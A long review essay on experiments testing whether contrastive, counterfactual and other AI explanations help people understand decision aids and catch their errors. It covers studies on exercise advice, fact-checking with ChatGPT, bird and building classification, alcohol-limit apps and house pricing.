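People who had seen contrasts with predicted answers did significantly better on a five-question test afterwards than people who had seen unilateral explanations. The gain was eight percentage points, or 0.4 of a question, and the experimenters did not check whether it lasted. While people were using the AI, the first group was not detectably less accurate, with 56% of answers correct compared with 58% for the unilateral group. People also seemed to learn more from contrasts with predicted answers than from contrasts with random ones, but that difference was not significant at the usual level.

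The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable. The researchers removed people who scored below 20% only from the groups with AI support, so the group without it kept its lowest scorers. This does not affect the comparison between contrastive and unilateral explanations, because the same rule applied to both groups.

### When the suggestion and the foil were both wrong

The gain in skill did not help people catch the AI's errors. Four of the 14 suggestions were wrong, and people rejected 42% of these (the hit rate) both in the group given a unilateral explanation and in the group given a contrast with the predicted answer.

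This result is much more precise than those of the maintenance experiments. The tests' degrees of freedom imply that 138 people saw unilateral explanations and 125 saw contrasts with predicted answers, so each group judged at least 500 wrong suggestions. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.22 standard deviations less overreliance with the contrast to 0.27 more. Based on the paper's other figures, that is roughly seven percentage points less to nine more. A large benefit, like the one the stroke experiment suggested for counterfactuals, is therefore unlikely under these conditions.

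Across the four groups with AI support, the reported averages imply that people rejected about 43% of wrong suggestions and 27% of correct ones. Those rates give a d′ of only about 0.4. When the suggestion was wrong, people chose the best exercise 14% of the time, which is only about a third of the times they rejected the suggestion. People without the AI chose the best exercise 29% of the time on the same questions.

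The researchers created the errors in a way that made them unusually hard to catch. When the AI gave a wrong suggestion, it chose the exercise that the model of laypeople ranked highest, which was never the right answer. Some participants would have chosen that exercise without any advice, so part of the 58% may be agreement rather than reliance. The foil was then the second most tempting wrong answer. In Natalie's case, the AI might recommend resistance training and explain why it was better than aerobics. Pilates would still be on the list of seven exercises, but the explanation would not direct anyone to it.

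Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people in this position compared two poor options and took the better one. They call for an experiment in which the foil is better than the AI's suggestion. Their random foils may have come a little closer to that. If the system drew the foil from all six of the other exercises, the foil would have been the right answer about one time in six when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Overreliance was four points lower with random foils than with unilateral explanations, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

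Participants who answered first were more likely to see a correct foil, because the foil was their own answer, which was sometimes right. Earlier research had found that people rely less on wrong advice when they answer before seeing it, but this group accepted 59% of the wrong suggestions. The researchers think the explanations were more persuasive because they directly countered the participant's own answer. For example, a participant who had correctly chosen pilates would have read why resistance training was better.

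Another possible reason is that when a person's first answer matched the AI's suggestion, the system had nothing to contrast and gave a unilateral explanation supporting that answer. The AI's errors were mistakes that people commonly make, so this must have happened fairly often when the AI was wrong. The people who most needed to see an alternative would then have seen only reasons to keep their wrong answer.

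A delayed benefit is still possible, because people who have become better at choosing exercises should be better able to notice a bad suggestion later. The experiment didn't test this, since people judged the wrong suggestions while they were still learning and the final test contained no suggestions. Experimenters could test it by giving people new suggestions after the training, some of them wrong, without any explanation.

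### Shorter explanations can take more effort

Narayanan and colleagues tested whether being shorter makes contrastive explanations easier to use. They asked people to predict which way a software agent would move in a maze. A complete explanation was a decision tree whose branches ended in moves, such as "up" or "left". In a contrastive explanation, some branches ended in "same as Alice" instead. Alice was another player, who moved up in the lower half of the maze and down in the upper half, and stayed put if something blocked her way. Participants had to memorise her rule.

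Each person made eight predictions, four with each kind of tree. Small trees had four or five endings, and large ones had nine or ten.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Significantly faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | Neither |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | Neither |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete |

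None of the differences in accuracy was significant. People also found small complete trees easier than contrastive trees of either size. Contrastive trees never had a significant advantage, even when they were about half as large, perhaps because people had to keep Alice's rule in mind. The results come from the 51 people who passed a practice test. Another 36 failed it, so the task may have suited only people comfortable with decision trees.

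These explanations described how an agent behaves throughout the maze, not why it made one move. They resemble telling a mechanic that the new aid gives the same diagnosis as the old alarm except when the oil is hot. That is an efficient description for someone who knows the old alarm well, but participants had only just learned Alice's rule and had no reason of their own to expect it. Contrast may work better when the task is to compare. Narayanan and colleagues cite an experiment by Amitai and Amir in which people picked the better of two agents more effectively from a summary of where the agents disagreed than from a complete summary of each.

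*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) examines explanations of single actions. A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent is a program that chooses actions using stored goals and beliefs about its situation. In the paper's example, an agent whose goal is to get coffee fetches its own staff card so that it can use the staff kitchen. A full answer to "why did you fetch your card?" has six parts, including that the agent's colleague Ann, who has a coffee machine, is not in her office. An answer to why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's needs only two, that it has a card and that it prefers to use its own.

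In 1,000 randomly generated decision structures, the full explanations varied greatly in length, but once they had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length. Winikoff then showed people scenarios involving a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none, and analysed the responses of 104 people. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios, the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. They did not rate either kind as better in quality or closer to the right level of detail.

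Contrastive answers increased trust compared with full answers. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive answers and 3.0 with full ones, and the gap for the drone was similar. In two of the six scenarios, people who saw contrastive answers were also more confident that the system had done the right thing. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation, so the gap may be partly because long explanations reduced trust.

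Winikoff describes the systems as trustworthy, so more confidence in them was reasonable. A checker could become just as confident in a less reliable aid and miss more errors. A study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, which Winikoff cites, is closer to fault detection. In that study, contrastive explanations helped people decide who was accountable for a collision or near miss, but did not improve their understanding. Those people already knew that something had gone wrong, which a checker has to find out.

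### Choosing the foil

People's mixed preferences in Winikoff's experiment may have depended on which alternative the contrastive answer addressed. In one scenario where they preferred the full answer, the contrastive answer explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. It left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip, because both methods require that. Winikoff suggests that people who had not been thinking of tossing the pancake found the answer irrelevant.

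The omission also matters for catching errors, because a contrast hides mistakes about anything the two options share. If the pancake was not ready, both ways of flipping it would be wrong, but the contrast omits the fact that needed checking. Similarly, if Ann is in her office after all, the full answer contains the coffee agent's false belief that she is out, but the contrast between two staff cards does not. If someone had asked why the agent fetched its card instead of going to Ann's office, the contrastive answer would have included that belief. The foil therefore partly determines which errors a person can find.

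Designers have several ways to choose a foil. Many algorithms use the output that came closest to being chosen, which reflects how the aid works but not necessarily what the person is wondering about. The system can ask the person for an answer first, but in the exercise experiment, people who answered first felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw a predicted foil. The system can also predict the person's answer from earlier human decisions, as Buçinca and colleagues did, or take the foil from an established guideline, which they propose for medicine. Winikoff's method for questions with no stated foil includes every reason relevant to any possible foil, which covers more errors but makes the explanation longer.

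The best foil for teaching may differ from the best one for catching errors. Suppose an aid reports 100 leaks, of which 70 are real, 25 are worn valves and 5 are normal pumps. If mechanics tend to mistake leaking pumps for normal ones, the foil "normal" will teach them most. But "normal" is the right answer for only 5 of the aid's 30 errors, while "worn valve" is right for the other 25. To help people catch errors, a designer would do better to choose the foil from records of the aid's mistakes than from records of people's mistakes. Both records lead to the same foil only when people's usual answer is right in the cases where the aid fails.

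This could explain why the exercise experiment found a gain in learning but not in error detection. The predicted foil represented a common misconception, which made it good for teaching, but it was never the right answer when the AI was wrong. However, a foil that can be right is not enough by itself to help people catch errors. The insulin aid had only two possible outputs, so the foil was right whenever the advice was wrong, but people still followed the advice more often with an explanation than without one.

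How an explanation uses the foil may matter as much as the choice of foil. The past examples in the insulin experiment showed when the alternative would be correct, but not whether it was correct now. The exercise explanations included some of the foil's advantages but always supported the AI's choice, whereas showing people language-model arguments for both answers has reduced overreliance in fact-checking. Two flow ranges are more neutral than either, because the mechanic can compare the reading with both and neither range favours the aid's diagnosis. An experiment could test whether that neutrality matters by giving two groups the same foil and ranges, and adding a sentence in support of the aid's diagnosis for only one group.

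## Persuasive and faulty explanations

An explanation can hide an aid's error by being persuasive, making a wrong output sound right, or by being faulty, giving wrong reasons for it. Suppose the aid reports a leak in a pump that actually has a blocked inlet. "The flow is far below normal" is true, but it makes the wrong diagnosis more convincing. "The oil level fell overnight" is faulty if the level didn't change. Explanations made people follow the insulin aid more often, and some experiments with other tasks measured how much of such agreement was with wrong advice.

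### Arguments for one side or both

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people recruited online to decide whether factual claims were true. The claims came from a collection whose writers had used facts from Wikipedia to try to fool readers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

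Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group of 16 saw only the claims, and another also saw ten Wikipedia passages chosen by a search program. A third group saw a one-sided explanation, in which the language model ChatGPT gave a verdict and a short argument for it. A fourth saw two arguments by ChatGPT, one for the claim and one against it, with no overall verdict. The last group saw both the passages and the one-sided explanation.

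ChatGPT's one-sided verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged claims correctly when the verdict was right and when it was wrong, including people in the groups that never saw it.

| What people saw | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
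| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Each claim was either true or false, so for people who saw the verdict, the last column is the hit rate, the share of wrong verdicts they rejected. People given a one-sided explanation rejected only 35% of wrong verdicts and did significantly worse on those claims than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones.

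You can't see this problem in the overall figures. Accuracy was 74% with the one-sided explanation and 73% with the passages, and people took about one minute per claim with the explanation, compared with two and a half with the passages. A designer who looked only at accuracy and time would choose the explanation.

Seeing arguments for and against a claim, rather than a one-sided explanation, significantly raised people's accuracy on the model's errors, from 35% to 56%. But it also raised their error rate on claims the model had got right, from 13% to 27%. Treating these figures as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of about 0.74 for the one-sided explanation and 0.76 for the two arguments. By this rough measure, which uses group averages, people became less likely to agree with the model but no better at telling when it was wrong.

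If the model judged 100 claims and got 22 wrong, the two arguments would help people avoid about 5 more of its errors but lead them to make about 11 more of their own. The arguments would improve overall accuracy only if the model were wrong more than 40% of the time.

The two arguments also had no clear advantage over the passages. When the model was wrong, accuracy was 56% with the arguments and 54% with the passages. When the model was right, it was 73% with the arguments and 79% with the passages. The first comparison is imprecise because each person saw only about four claims that the model got wrong. Its approximate 95% interval runs from 16 points worse with the arguments to 20 points better.

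The passages were also a limited safeguard, partly because ChatGPT had based its explanations on the same ten passages. For about 18% of the claims, the passages lacked some of the evidence needed, and ChatGPT's verdicts on those claims were less accurate. Missing evidence could therefore lead to a wrong verdict and also leave people unable to check it.

Si and colleagues call the paired arguments "contrastive", but the display showed no verdict to contrast with a foil. It added an argument for the other answer and removed the verdict that the one-sided explanation included, and either change could have reduced overreliance. Showing another group both arguments and the verdict would separate the two effects.

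### Would a newer model change the result?

Si and colleagues published the study in June 2024 but generated the explanations in July and August 2023 with GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. A better model would give fewer wrong verdicts, but those might be harder to catch, because people often relied on flaws in ChatGPT's writing to spot errors.

People who saw a one-sided explanation and overruled a wrong verdict most often did so because the explanation contradicted itself (41%). For example, ChatGPT rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave a place of death and a cemetery that confirmed it. ChatGPT also sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side, and people who saw both arguments often noticed that the two reached the same conclusion. A model that argued fluently for either answer would remove both clues.

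Other studies also found that language models can mislead people who are checking facts. *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model's wrong labels misled online workers, although the workers were less confident when they made these mistakes. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised experiment with political headlines, which found that a model's fact-checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

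Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, used Qwen2.5-14B, a newer model small enough to run locally. Each of their 208 participants saw eight claims, each with the model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two documents they could open. Some explanations justified the verdict, while others gave reasons for the model's certainty or uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents. A control version only restated the verdict and the percentage.

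In a pilot, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The experimenters therefore stopped asking whether the claim was true and instead asked whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, which is closer to error detection. They also limited people to five minutes per claim.

Participants most often named the documents as the most useful source, whether or not the AI was right. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. This supports giving people evidence they can inspect, but participants' judgments of usefulness don't measure how often they caught the AI's errors. No group saw arguments for both answers, so the experiment does not replicate the comparison by Si and colleagues.

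### Switching to wrong advice

Persuasion is easier to measure if people answer before they see the advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The AI was right in 11 cases.

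People switched to the wrong answer 34% of the time when the AI contradicted a correct first answer, and to the right answer 48% of the time when it contradicted a wrong one. So they could tell good suggestions from bad ones to some extent.

One group saw no explanation, and the others saw feature importance as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text. Text was especially persuasive for people with no experience of AI, who switched to wrong suggestions 73% of the time and to correct ones 77% of the time. With text, people who had experience of AI switched to wrong suggestions 37% of the time and to correct ones 51% of the time. Experience offered less protection with the bar chart, where experienced people switched to wrong suggestions (59%) more often than to correct ones (53%).

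These breakdowns are exploratory, and Spillner and colleagues did not test the differences between the subgroups' rates of switching to wrong and correct suggestions. The text and bar chart also came from a second round of the study, which used a different model from the one used for the highlights and the group without explanations. Some of the apparent effect of format may therefore come from differences in which cases the AI got wrong.

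Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling readers to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw the explanation did not follow it. Everyone's first answer in that case had agreed with the AI. Across the study, when the AI agreed with people's first answer, they changed that answer in fewer than 1% of cases and spent about half as long on their final answer as when it disagreed.

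People may therefore pay little attention to an explanation when they have made the same mistake as the aid. The study tested only feature importance, but the concern applies to any kind of explanation, because even a contrast with the right answer can't help someone who doesn't read it.

### Correct advice with incorrect explanations

Faulty explanations can accompany correct advice, which raises a different problem. Two studies led by Philipp Spitzer at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tested this combination. In *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), 160 people classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They judged six buildings alone, then twelve with whatever support their group received, then another six alone.

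The advice was always correct. The incorrect explanations, written by the language model GPT-4o, described features of the wrong style. For example, an explanation for a Georgian house might wrongly describe geometric decoration as typical of the Georgian style. The researchers avoided features that participants could rule out just by looking at the photograph, although they could also open a description of each style.

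| Support for the 12 buildings | Correct with support | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice with incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

All the advice in the study was correct, so the study measured only how often people wrongly rejected it. They rejected 14% of the advice when the explanations were incorrect and 7.5% when the explanations were correct, a significant difference. But they did not reject significantly more advice with incorrect explanations than with no explanation, so the difference could mostly reflect the benefit of correct explanations.

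At the end, participants described and explained each style in their own words, and a language model graded their responses. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored significantly lower than those who had received only advice, even though they had mostly given the right answers during the task.

The direct comparisons do not establish the stronger claim in the paper's abstract, that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task afterwards. The group's accuracy on the last six buildings was not significantly lower than that of any other group, and it had improved since the start. People who have learned the wrong signs of a style might still be worse at noticing a bad classification later, but no one in this study saw wrong advice.

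### Birds that did not match

The other study, *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), included wrong advice. Its 136 participants identified birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and an explanation. Each person saw three birds for each of the four combinations of right or wrong advice and correct or incorrect explanation.

Half the explanations were in words, and half were the three training pictures that the software rated most similar to the bird. An explanation counted as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, even when that species was wrong. A correct set of pictures therefore showed three birds of the named species, and an incorrect set included at least two of other species.

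The matching pictures are close to a normative explanation, but unlike the drawings in QuickDraw, they show examples of the output the aid chose, even when that output is wrong. The software also selected them for their similarity to the bird being identified, so they were not necessarily typical of the species.

Pictures that matched the AI's advice also made experts less likely to catch its errors. When experts had first identified a bird correctly and then received wrong advice, they kept their answer 29% of the time if the pictures matched that advice and 57% if the pictures did not. Since no group received advice without an explanation, the study cannot show whether matching pictures are worse than none.

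Some of the mismatched pictures may have helped by revealing the right answer. In one case, the AI named an orange-crowned warbler but showed three Tennessee warblers, the correct species. The pictures had no labels, so participants had to recognise the birds. This may be why the mismatches did not help non-experts keep their correct answers.

When the AI was right, mismatched explanations made people less likely to correct their own mistakes. Non-experts took up correct advice at a rate 26 percentage points lower with mismatched pictures than with matching ones. For explanations in words, the difference was only 3 points.

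The effect on overall team performance is less clear. Whether explanations were correct had no significant effect in the main analysis, perhaps because the fall in overreliance offset the fall in the use of good advice. Non-experts who saw pictures were right 49% of the time when the pictures matched and 37% when they did not. With explanations in words, the figures were 49% and 43%. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that faulty explanations affect team performance, but they base this on subgroup comparisons like these.

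In this study, mismatches were equally common with right and wrong advice, so they didn't help people tell the two apart. They could be a useful warning in an aid whose explanations are wrong mainly when its outputs are wrong. If mismatches accompanied 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones, someone who rejected every output with a mismatch and accepted the rest would have a d′ of about 1.5.

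### Implications for contrasts and counterfactuals

None of these experiments tested a contrastive or counterfactual explanation in the narrow sense, so their implications for those kinds are inferences. One inference is that a contrast adds information that the designer could get wrong. Suppose normal pumps show flows from 8.3 to 9.0 litres a minute and leaking pumps from 7.8 to 8.4, but poor records put the lower limit for normal pumps at 8.5. A reading of 8.35 fits both true ranges, but to the mechanic it would appear to fit only the leak range, as if a normal pump had been ruled out. An explanation that gave only the leak range would not create that false impression.

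If contrasts are good at teaching people which differences matter, faulty ones may also be just as good at teaching false distinctions. In the exercise experiment, contrasts with a predicted answer improved people's later choices, but those explanations drew on an expert's judgements.

A counterfactual can also be faulty, but a designer can often test it. If an explanation gives 8.38 as the flow at which the diagnosis changes to "normal", the designer can enter 8.38 and check whether the diagnosis changes. A similar test would have exposed the false counterfactuals in the hiring experiment.

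A counterfactual that passes that test is faithful, meaning that it correctly represents how the model behaves. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes the experiment by Warren and colleagues, Sun (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people. A faithful counterfactual can accompany a wrong diagnosis, and it may be most useful when it sounds implausible, like the one about a single degree of oil temperature. A designer who removed odd counterfactuals to make the aid more convincing would also remove some of the best clues to its errors.

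## Tests of whether people understand the system

A person has to work out what a counterfactual implies about the aid before they can notice that it is implausible. Many researchers therefore test whether counterfactuals help people understand a system, usually by asking them to predict its output for new cases. These tests measure a different ability from error detection, but they are easier to run because every case counts towards the score, not just the few that the aid gets wrong.

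### Predicting an aid and judging it

Suppose the pump aid, because it was trained on bad records, reports a leak whenever the flow is below 8.38 litres a minute, although only pumps below 8.20 are leaking. Maria and Tom each see 20 pumps, including four with flows between 8.20 and 8.38 that the aid wrongly reports as leaking. Maria has learned from counterfactuals that the aid switches at 8.38, and she predicts all 20 outputs correctly. But she knows no other rule to compare with the aid's, so she accepts all 20 diagnoses and misses the four errors. Tom doesn't know where the aid switches and gets five predictions wrong, but he looks under each pump for oil and rejects all four wrong diagnoses.

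Suppose a decision aid reports either that a pump is leaking or that it isn't. Experimenters score people's predictions against the aid's report, and their error detection against the true state of the pump. If the aid is right in every test case, the correct answers are the same on both tests, so a high score could mean that someone has learned how the aid works or just that they know about pumps. When the aid is wrong, a person can do well on both tests only by giving different answers to "What will the aid report?" and "Is the pump leaking?"

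### Similar accuracy, different satisfaction

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones, which name a feature as the reason for an output but don't say what change would alter it. Their 127 participants used an app that decides whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on weight, gender, units drunk, drinking time and whether the person's stomach is full. For example, if John was over the limit after drinking four units, one group read that he would have been under it if he had drunk three. A second group read that he was over it because he drank four, and a control group read only that he was over it.

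Participants predicted the app's decision for 40 people, and after each prediction they saw the right answer and the explanation. They then made 40 more predictions without feedback.

| What people read | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

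For accuracy, only the difference between counterfactuals and the control was significant. It amounts to fewer than four of the 80 cases.

People who read counterfactuals gave significantly higher ratings for satisfaction and trust than those who read causal explanations, although the two groups predicted about equally well. The insulin experiment found a similar gap between people's impressions and their predictions. Warren and colleagues worry that such gaps could lead people to trust an app more without learning how it works. But in their experiment, neither group's ratings differed significantly from the control group's. Causal explanations may have lowered satisfaction more than counterfactuals raised it, perhaps because an explanation like "he drank four units" only repeats a number already on the screen.

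Participants saw each explanation only after they had answered, so the experiment measures what they carried over from earlier cases, whereas a mechanic would see the explanation together with the diagnosis. Predictions about gender and stomach fullness, which had two possible values each, improved between the two rounds, but predictions about weight, units and drinking time did not, whichever explanation people had read. A pump's flow, like weight, can take many values, so a mechanic may find it harder to learn the aid's rule from examples.

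### Deciding whether to drive

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, used the same alcohol app and added an unfamiliar one that supposedly decides whether a chemical is safe to handle. For the chemical cases, they reused the values from the alcohol cases but changed the labels, so that units of alcohol became pH and a full or empty stomach became a technical code.

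Four experiments each had between 173 and 186 participants. Participants first rated how helpful the explanations were for 16 of the app's decisions, then judged 16 new cases without seeing the app's answer. In the first experiment, they predicted what the app would decide. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted no better after reading them.

In the second experiment, participants imagined that each new case described themselves, and said whether they would be willing to drive or handle the chemical. Counterfactuals did lead to significantly more correct decisions overall, but the reported confidence intervals imply that people who had read them were right about 15 percentage points more often when it was safe to go ahead and about 8 points less often when it was not.

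Both differences mean these people said "yes" more often. They refused needlessly less often, but they were also more willing to drive when they were over the limit. Much of the effect could therefore be a change in response bias, like the one that would halve Ruth's false alarms and make her miss more errors.

Celar and Byrne suggest instead that people learn more from an explanation that mentions the bad outcome. A counterfactual mentions it when the person was under the limit ("he would have been over the limit if…"), and a causal explanation mentions it when the person was over. That could produce the same pattern. Either way, overall accuracy rose by about 3.5 points, but it fell in the cases where a mistake is most dangerous.

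### An app that was always wrong

In the last two experiments, Celar and Byrne reversed all the app's decisions and explanations. For example, the app might report that someone was over the limit because they had drunk few units. The table shows how often people's answers matched the app's in each of the four experiments. Guessing would produce a match 50% of the time.

| Task | App's decisions | Alcohol (familiar) | Chemicals (unfamiliar) |
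|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the app | Correct | 66% | 56% |
| Make one's own decision | Correct | 63% | 57% |
| Predict the app | Incorrect | 42% | 52% |
| Make one's own decision | Incorrect | 43% | 53% |

Celar and Byrne call these figures accuracy, but in the last two rows a low figure can reflect good judgement. When people's own decisions about driving matched the faulty app 43% of the time, they matched the correct formula the other 57% of the time. That is only 6 points below the figure for people who had seen the correct app.

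Familiarity made people worse at predicting the faulty app, probably because they knew something about alcohol and expected the app's decisions to match what they knew. Suppose the app had reported that several heavy drinkers were under the limit. When people had to predict its decision about another heavy drinker, its earlier decisions suggested "under", but their own knowledge suggested "over". Celar and Byrne think people relied on their knowledge because they assumed the app was meant to give correct answers and could do so. With the chemicals, people had little knowledge that could conflict with the app's earlier decisions.

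A rough calculation supports this account, though it compares separate groups of people. Let k be the percentage of cases in which people would match the correct formula from their own knowledge, and let s be the number of points by which the app's examples shift their answers towards its rule. For alcohol, the correct app gives k + s = 66. People who predicted the faulty app's answers matched the correct formula in 100 − 42 = 58% of cases, so k − s = 58. That makes k = 62 and s = 4. For chemicals, the same method gives k = 52 and s = 4. The examples seem to have taught people equally little about both apps, and the difference lies almost entirely in what people already knew.

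Someone who realised that the app was always wrong could have predicted its answers well by reversing their own judgement. Few people can have done this consistently, because the familiar app was not the easier one to predict. The others may have noticed individual mistakes without seeing the pattern, or expected the app to do better next time.

Helpfulness ratings come closer to measuring whether people noticed errors. When the app was wrong, people found its explanations much less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, which suggests they recognised some of the alcohol explanations as false. If counterfactuals made errors easier to notice, people should have rated the false counterfactuals about alcohol lower than the false causal explanations. But they rated the two kinds equally helpful for predicting the app's output, and the difference in ratings for making their own decisions fell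 just short of significance (p = 0.06).

This is weak evidence about catching errors, because participants didn't have to say whether a decision was wrong. The faulty app was wrong every time, so there were no correct outputs to reject by mistake. Its explanations were also wrong, which should have made the errors unusually easy to spot. Celar and Byrne recommend testing incorrect decisions with correct explanations and varying how often the app errs. Those tests would be much closer to a mechanic's situation.

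### Reading too much into an explanation

People can also understand what an explanation contains and still draw conclusions it does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, with 200 people and four kinds of explanation for predictions of disease risk. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer, one about information the explanation gave and one about information it left out. For example, a counterfactual might state that a patient would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 30. This does not mean that glucose and body mass index are the two most important factors in the prediction.

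Only 53% of participants correctly judged the statement about what the counterfactual showed, and 39% recognised what it left out. Although low, the 39% was significantly higher than for any other kind of explanation. Participants were much better at judging what feature importance (68%) and a chart of the effect of changing two inputs (85%) showed, but they were also more likely to draw conclusions that these explanations didn't support.

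Confusion may explain part of this advantage for counterfactuals. "Impossible to infer" was always the right answer to questions about missing information, so anyone who chose it because they hadn't understood the explanation would have been marked correct. Participants did find counterfactuals harder to understand than feature importance or the chart. But Xuan and colleagues found that the least confident participants chose "impossible to infer" only slightly more often than average, so confusion probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

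With feature importance, people who read too much into the explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. With counterfactuals, the two groups' confidence didn't differ significantly. A mechanic who learns that the diagnosis would have changed at a flow of 8.38 may wrongly conclude that flow is the most important reading and not check the pressure, especially if they are certain. But Xuan and colleagues explained only correct predictions, so their results don't show whether such misunderstandings lead people to miss the system's errors.

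### Intervals and reliance

A counterfactual that gives an interval provides more information than one that gives a single value. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* found that intervals increased reliance, and it also reports that they improved understanding. The study's 236 participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses in three rounds, and the explanations described changes to a house that would have lowered the AI's price by €50,000.

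In the first round, participants saw the AI's price and an explanation before giving their own estimate. Those who saw intervals came significantly closer to the true price than those who saw no explanation, but did not differ significantly from those who saw single-value counterfactuals or feature importance. The paper describes this result as better understanding. In the second round, participants predicted the AI's price without seeing it, and the groups did equally well.

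The first result could come from people following the AI more closely. Suppose a house is worth €400,000, the AI's price is €420,000, and a participant would have guessed €480,000. Moving halfway towards the AI's price cuts the error from €80,000 to €50,000, even if the participant understands nothing about the AI. The second round tests understanding better, and the intervals had no detectable benefit in that round.

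The increase in reliance came from the third round, in which participants chose for each house whether to let the AI set the price or set it themselves. The increase disappeared when the experimenters hid three of each house's ten features.

The extra reliance may have been warranted on average, since people tended to make larger errors when they priced a house themselves. But that comparison doesn't show whether the AI did better on the additional houses that the interval group handed to it. All the groups had used the same AI and received feedback on 40 houses, so the interval group had no better evidence that the AI was accurate. The experimenters acknowledge that they would have to vary the AI's accuracy to find out whether people's trust was justified.

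Participants also could not use this choice to reject a wrong output, because they made it before seeing the AI's price. They were deciding whether to delegate the task, as if the mechanic had to either inspect a pump or agree in advance to accept the aid's report. An explanation could improve these decisions on average without helping anyone recognise a wrong output.

### Letting people control the counterfactuals

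If a single counterfactual leaves out something the mechanic needs to know, the designer could let the mechanic ask for others. People who explore an aid this way often see more information than people given a fixed explanation, so any benefit may come from the extra information rather than from control over what they see. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tried to separate these two effects in a 2026 laboratory study in Karlsruhe, *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*.

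The 64 participants, mostly technical students, spent 30 minutes working out how a program classified cases described by five numbers labelled A to E. Everyone could choose among the same ten cases and request as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked. The settings that produced the counterfactuals were fixed for one group and changed at random by the system for another. A third group used sliders to decide which numbers the counterfactuals should change or leave alone.

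| | Fixed | Random | User control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

People with control explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, counting the cases they selected and the sets they requested, but they did not score detectably higher on the test of understanding. They also found the task more demanding and frustrating, and thought they understood the program less well. With about 21 people in each group, the 95% interval for the effect of control on tested understanding runs from roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.6 better, so a large benefit is unlikely in this task, though a small one is possible.

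Kölmel and colleagues used meaningless labels so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. This makes the test of understanding cleaner, but it also removes one of the main ways that counterfactuals could expose an error. A mechanic with sliders could check whether one degree of oil temperature changes the diagnosis and would know that it shouldn't, but nobody knows whether one unit of B should change F. A fair test of whether control helps people catch errors would need a task they know something about and an aid that is sometimes wrong.

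### When understanding and error detection diverge

To find out whether tests of understanding can replace tests of error detection, researchers need to give both to the same people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) did this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Some participants saw the formula a model used to price New York apartments, while others saw only its prices. The formula used either two features of the apartment or eight. The experiments did not test contrastive or counterfactual explanations.

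In the first experiment, people predicted the model's price for each apartment, saw the price the model gave, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. Ten of the 12 apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. Everyone saw the same model prices, so only the way the model was presented could affect the results.

People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model best, but people who saw a formula corrected the inflated prices less than people who saw none. General trust in the model does not seem to explain this, because on the ordinary apartments people followed the simple, visible model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one.

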